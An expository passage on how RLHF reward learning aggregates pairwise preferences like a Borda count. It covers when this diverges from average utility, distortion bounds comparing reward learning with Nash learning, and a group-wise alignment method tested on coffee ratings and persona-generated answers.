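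The scores also depend on which responses people compare. Suppose c comes up only a third as often as a or b. Comparisons between a and b then make up more of the data, and a gets the highest score instead of b. If c comes up half as often, a and b tie. When developers draw the two responses in each pair independently, the scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Nehring's generalised Borda rules have the same form, but Nehring chooses the weights on principle, while here they depend on what the developers happened to sample. Many paraphrases of one answer can therefore shift the scores, as clones do in an election.

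Even the weighted version can fail if developers do not draw the two responses independently. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the equivalence when every pair receives the same number of votes and notes that it may not hold otherwise. This matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, *Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025).

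### When the scores depart from average utility

Even if all the conditions hold, the response with the highest score may not have the highest average utility. Suppose there are only two responses. For 60 per cent of people x is better than y by 2 units of utility, and for the other 40 per cent it is worse by 10. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with their own utilities as the scores. The share of comparisons that x wins is then

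0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−10) ≈ 0.53.

So x gets the higher fitted score, although its average utility is lower by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8.

The minority's large loss barely shows in the data because σ flattens out. Someone with 2 units at stake chooses the response that is better for them 88 per cent of the time, and someone with 10 at stake can do so at most 100 per cent of the time. If the minority lost 1,000 units instead of 10, x would still win 53 per cent of comparisons. Enough comparisons from one identifiable person would reveal how much they had at stake, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Pooling the answers of many unidentified people destroys this information.

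Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few students who need them.

The Borda order does match average utility if people's deviations from each response's average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. This fails when one response is divisive and another is not. It can fail even if a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair, as in another of their examples:

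| | 60% of people | 30% | 10% | Average utility | Borda score per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

No method can always recover the order of average utility from this data, because different utilities can produce the same choices, just as they can produce the same rankings.

Hidden context can also arise when people answer different questions. In one public dataset, some comparisons reflect which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained on both kinds of comparison preferred the harmful response to a safe one 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on harmlessness. Another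 model, which predicted a range of scores for each response, preferred the harmful response 32 per cent of the time. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced this to 13 per cent without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. The experiment does not show that Borda aggregation in particular caused these errors, because a plain average of the two criteria could also let helpfulness outweigh harm.

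### How much utility can reward learning lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to what a method delivers. They use the same model of noisy choices as Alipour and Goyal, in which utilities lie between 0 and 1 and someone with a gap of g chooses the better response with probability σ(βg). When β is large, so that mistakes are rare, the bounds are roughly:

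| Method | No limit on retraining | Language model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | Between β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback skips the scores. It looks for a policy, meaning a probability for each response, that wins at least half the time against any other permitted policy. Its guarantee follows from an inequality that holds for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

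σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − kv), where k = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Let u be a person's utility from the Nash policy's response and v their utility from the best policy's response. Since the Nash policy wins at least half the time, the left side is at least zero on average. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4k times that of the best policy, so its distortion is at most

1/(4k) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

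The Borda winner is guaranteed to win at least half the time only against an average opponent, and it may lose to the best response. The proof for the Borda count therefore applies the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

If people choose their worst response over their best 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6. The bound is then 2.34 for Nash learning and 5.5 for the Borda count. Alipour and Goyal's later bound for the Borda count is exactly twice the Nash bound, or about 4.7.

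An example with β = 5 shows why no method can do much better with one comparison per person. Just under 20 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from response s and 0 from everything else. The rest get 0 from s and 0.1 from every other response. Every comparison splits evenly, so no method can distinguish s from the other responses using the data, even though s has an average utility of 0.20 and every other response has an average of 0.08.

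Nash learning does not help in the 60/40 example either, because with two responses it always gives the one that wins more comparisons, which is x. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that under both methods even the slightest majority always gets its preferred response. They propose a policy that gives each response a probability closer to the share of people who like it best.

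### When the model must stay close to its starting point

Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its original probabilities. Under this limit reward learning can do far worse than Nash learning. Take three responses and β = 5, a version of an example from Gölz and colleagues:

| | 2.5% of people | 97.5% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
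| b | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.975 |

Suppose that out of every 1,000 responses drawn for comparison, 998 are c, one is a and one is b. Almost all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. Response b wins 3.1 per cent of these and a wins 3.0 per cent, so b gets a higher score than a, although a would win 71 per cent of direct comparisons with b.

This would not matter if the language model could switch to c. But if it almost never produced c to begin with, the limit may allow it only to shift probability between a and b. Reward learning shifts the probability to b, whose average utility is about an eighth of a's. In examples like this, the loss grows exponentially with β, and it can be unbounded for any β if developers' draws of the two responses in a pair are correlated.

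The example requires people to compare responses very different from those the language model usually gives. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a result by Kazusato Oko and colleagues that the distortion of reward learning is at most proportional to β if both responses come from the starting model and developers cap extreme scores. The exponential loss is therefore more a reason to sample responses carefully than to abandon reward learning.

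### Guarantees for groups

A guarantee about average utility does not protect any particular group. Brodkey and colleagues note that a chatbot with user accounts often has some information about its users and can respond to them differently. Developers could run Nash learning separately for each group if the groups didn't overlap. But they do, and treating every combination as a new group would leave too little data on each.

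The method keeps a policy for every group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. After the user makes one comparison, the method updates all of those policies. With enough data, the distortion in every group is at most the Nash bound, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the limit on retraining allows the chatbot to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

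They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, and other people's ratings served as utilities to measure the results. A second test used synthetic ratings of six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing 16 personas. The average distortion in the worst-served group was:

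| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With the coffees, Nash learning did worse than random choice for the worst-served group. It raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it in several groups. In these tests people always chose the option they rated higher, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. With noisy choices (β = 4), the group method still beat Nash learning, by 1.09 to 1.27 for the coffees and 1.06 to 1.32 for the answers. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, so the gains might be smaller for groups chosen without that information.

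In the 60/40 example, this approach solves the problem if the chatbot can tell which users prefer y. It doesn't help when one decision applies to everyone, such as a policy for allocating donated kidneys. For these decisions, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. The method requires estimates of each person's or group's utilities on a common scale, which pooled comparisons cannot provide.

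### Broad compromise or lost intensity?

Halpern and colleagues interpret Borda aggregation more favourably, explaining that it gives high scores to responses that most people find acceptable against most alternatives, and low scores to polarising ones. They also report the usual criticism, that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. But the Borda count can select a compromise only if there is one among the responses people compare. With two responses it is the same as majority rule, so in the 60/40 example it selects the one that 40 per cent of people strongly dislike.

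Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are many responses, a response's Borda score is its percentile in each person's utility ranking, averaged across people. If a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, a response that rises from average to one standard deviation above average gains 34 percentile points, while rising by another standard deviation adds only 14. Very strong likes and dislikes therefore count for less than they would in a utilitarian sum.

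This is a serious fault when the person with the strong preference is a student who cannot afford college without a grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Using percentiles also prevents people from gaining unlimited influence by claiming an enormous stake, although they can still misreport which response they prefer.

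Pairwise choices don't show how much a person would lose or why, so a developer who wants to protect the student without rewarding extremism needs other information. Asking each person for slightly more may help show how much they would lose. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person, instead of one, are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. They also note that the time someone takes to choose can be evidence of how strongly they feel.
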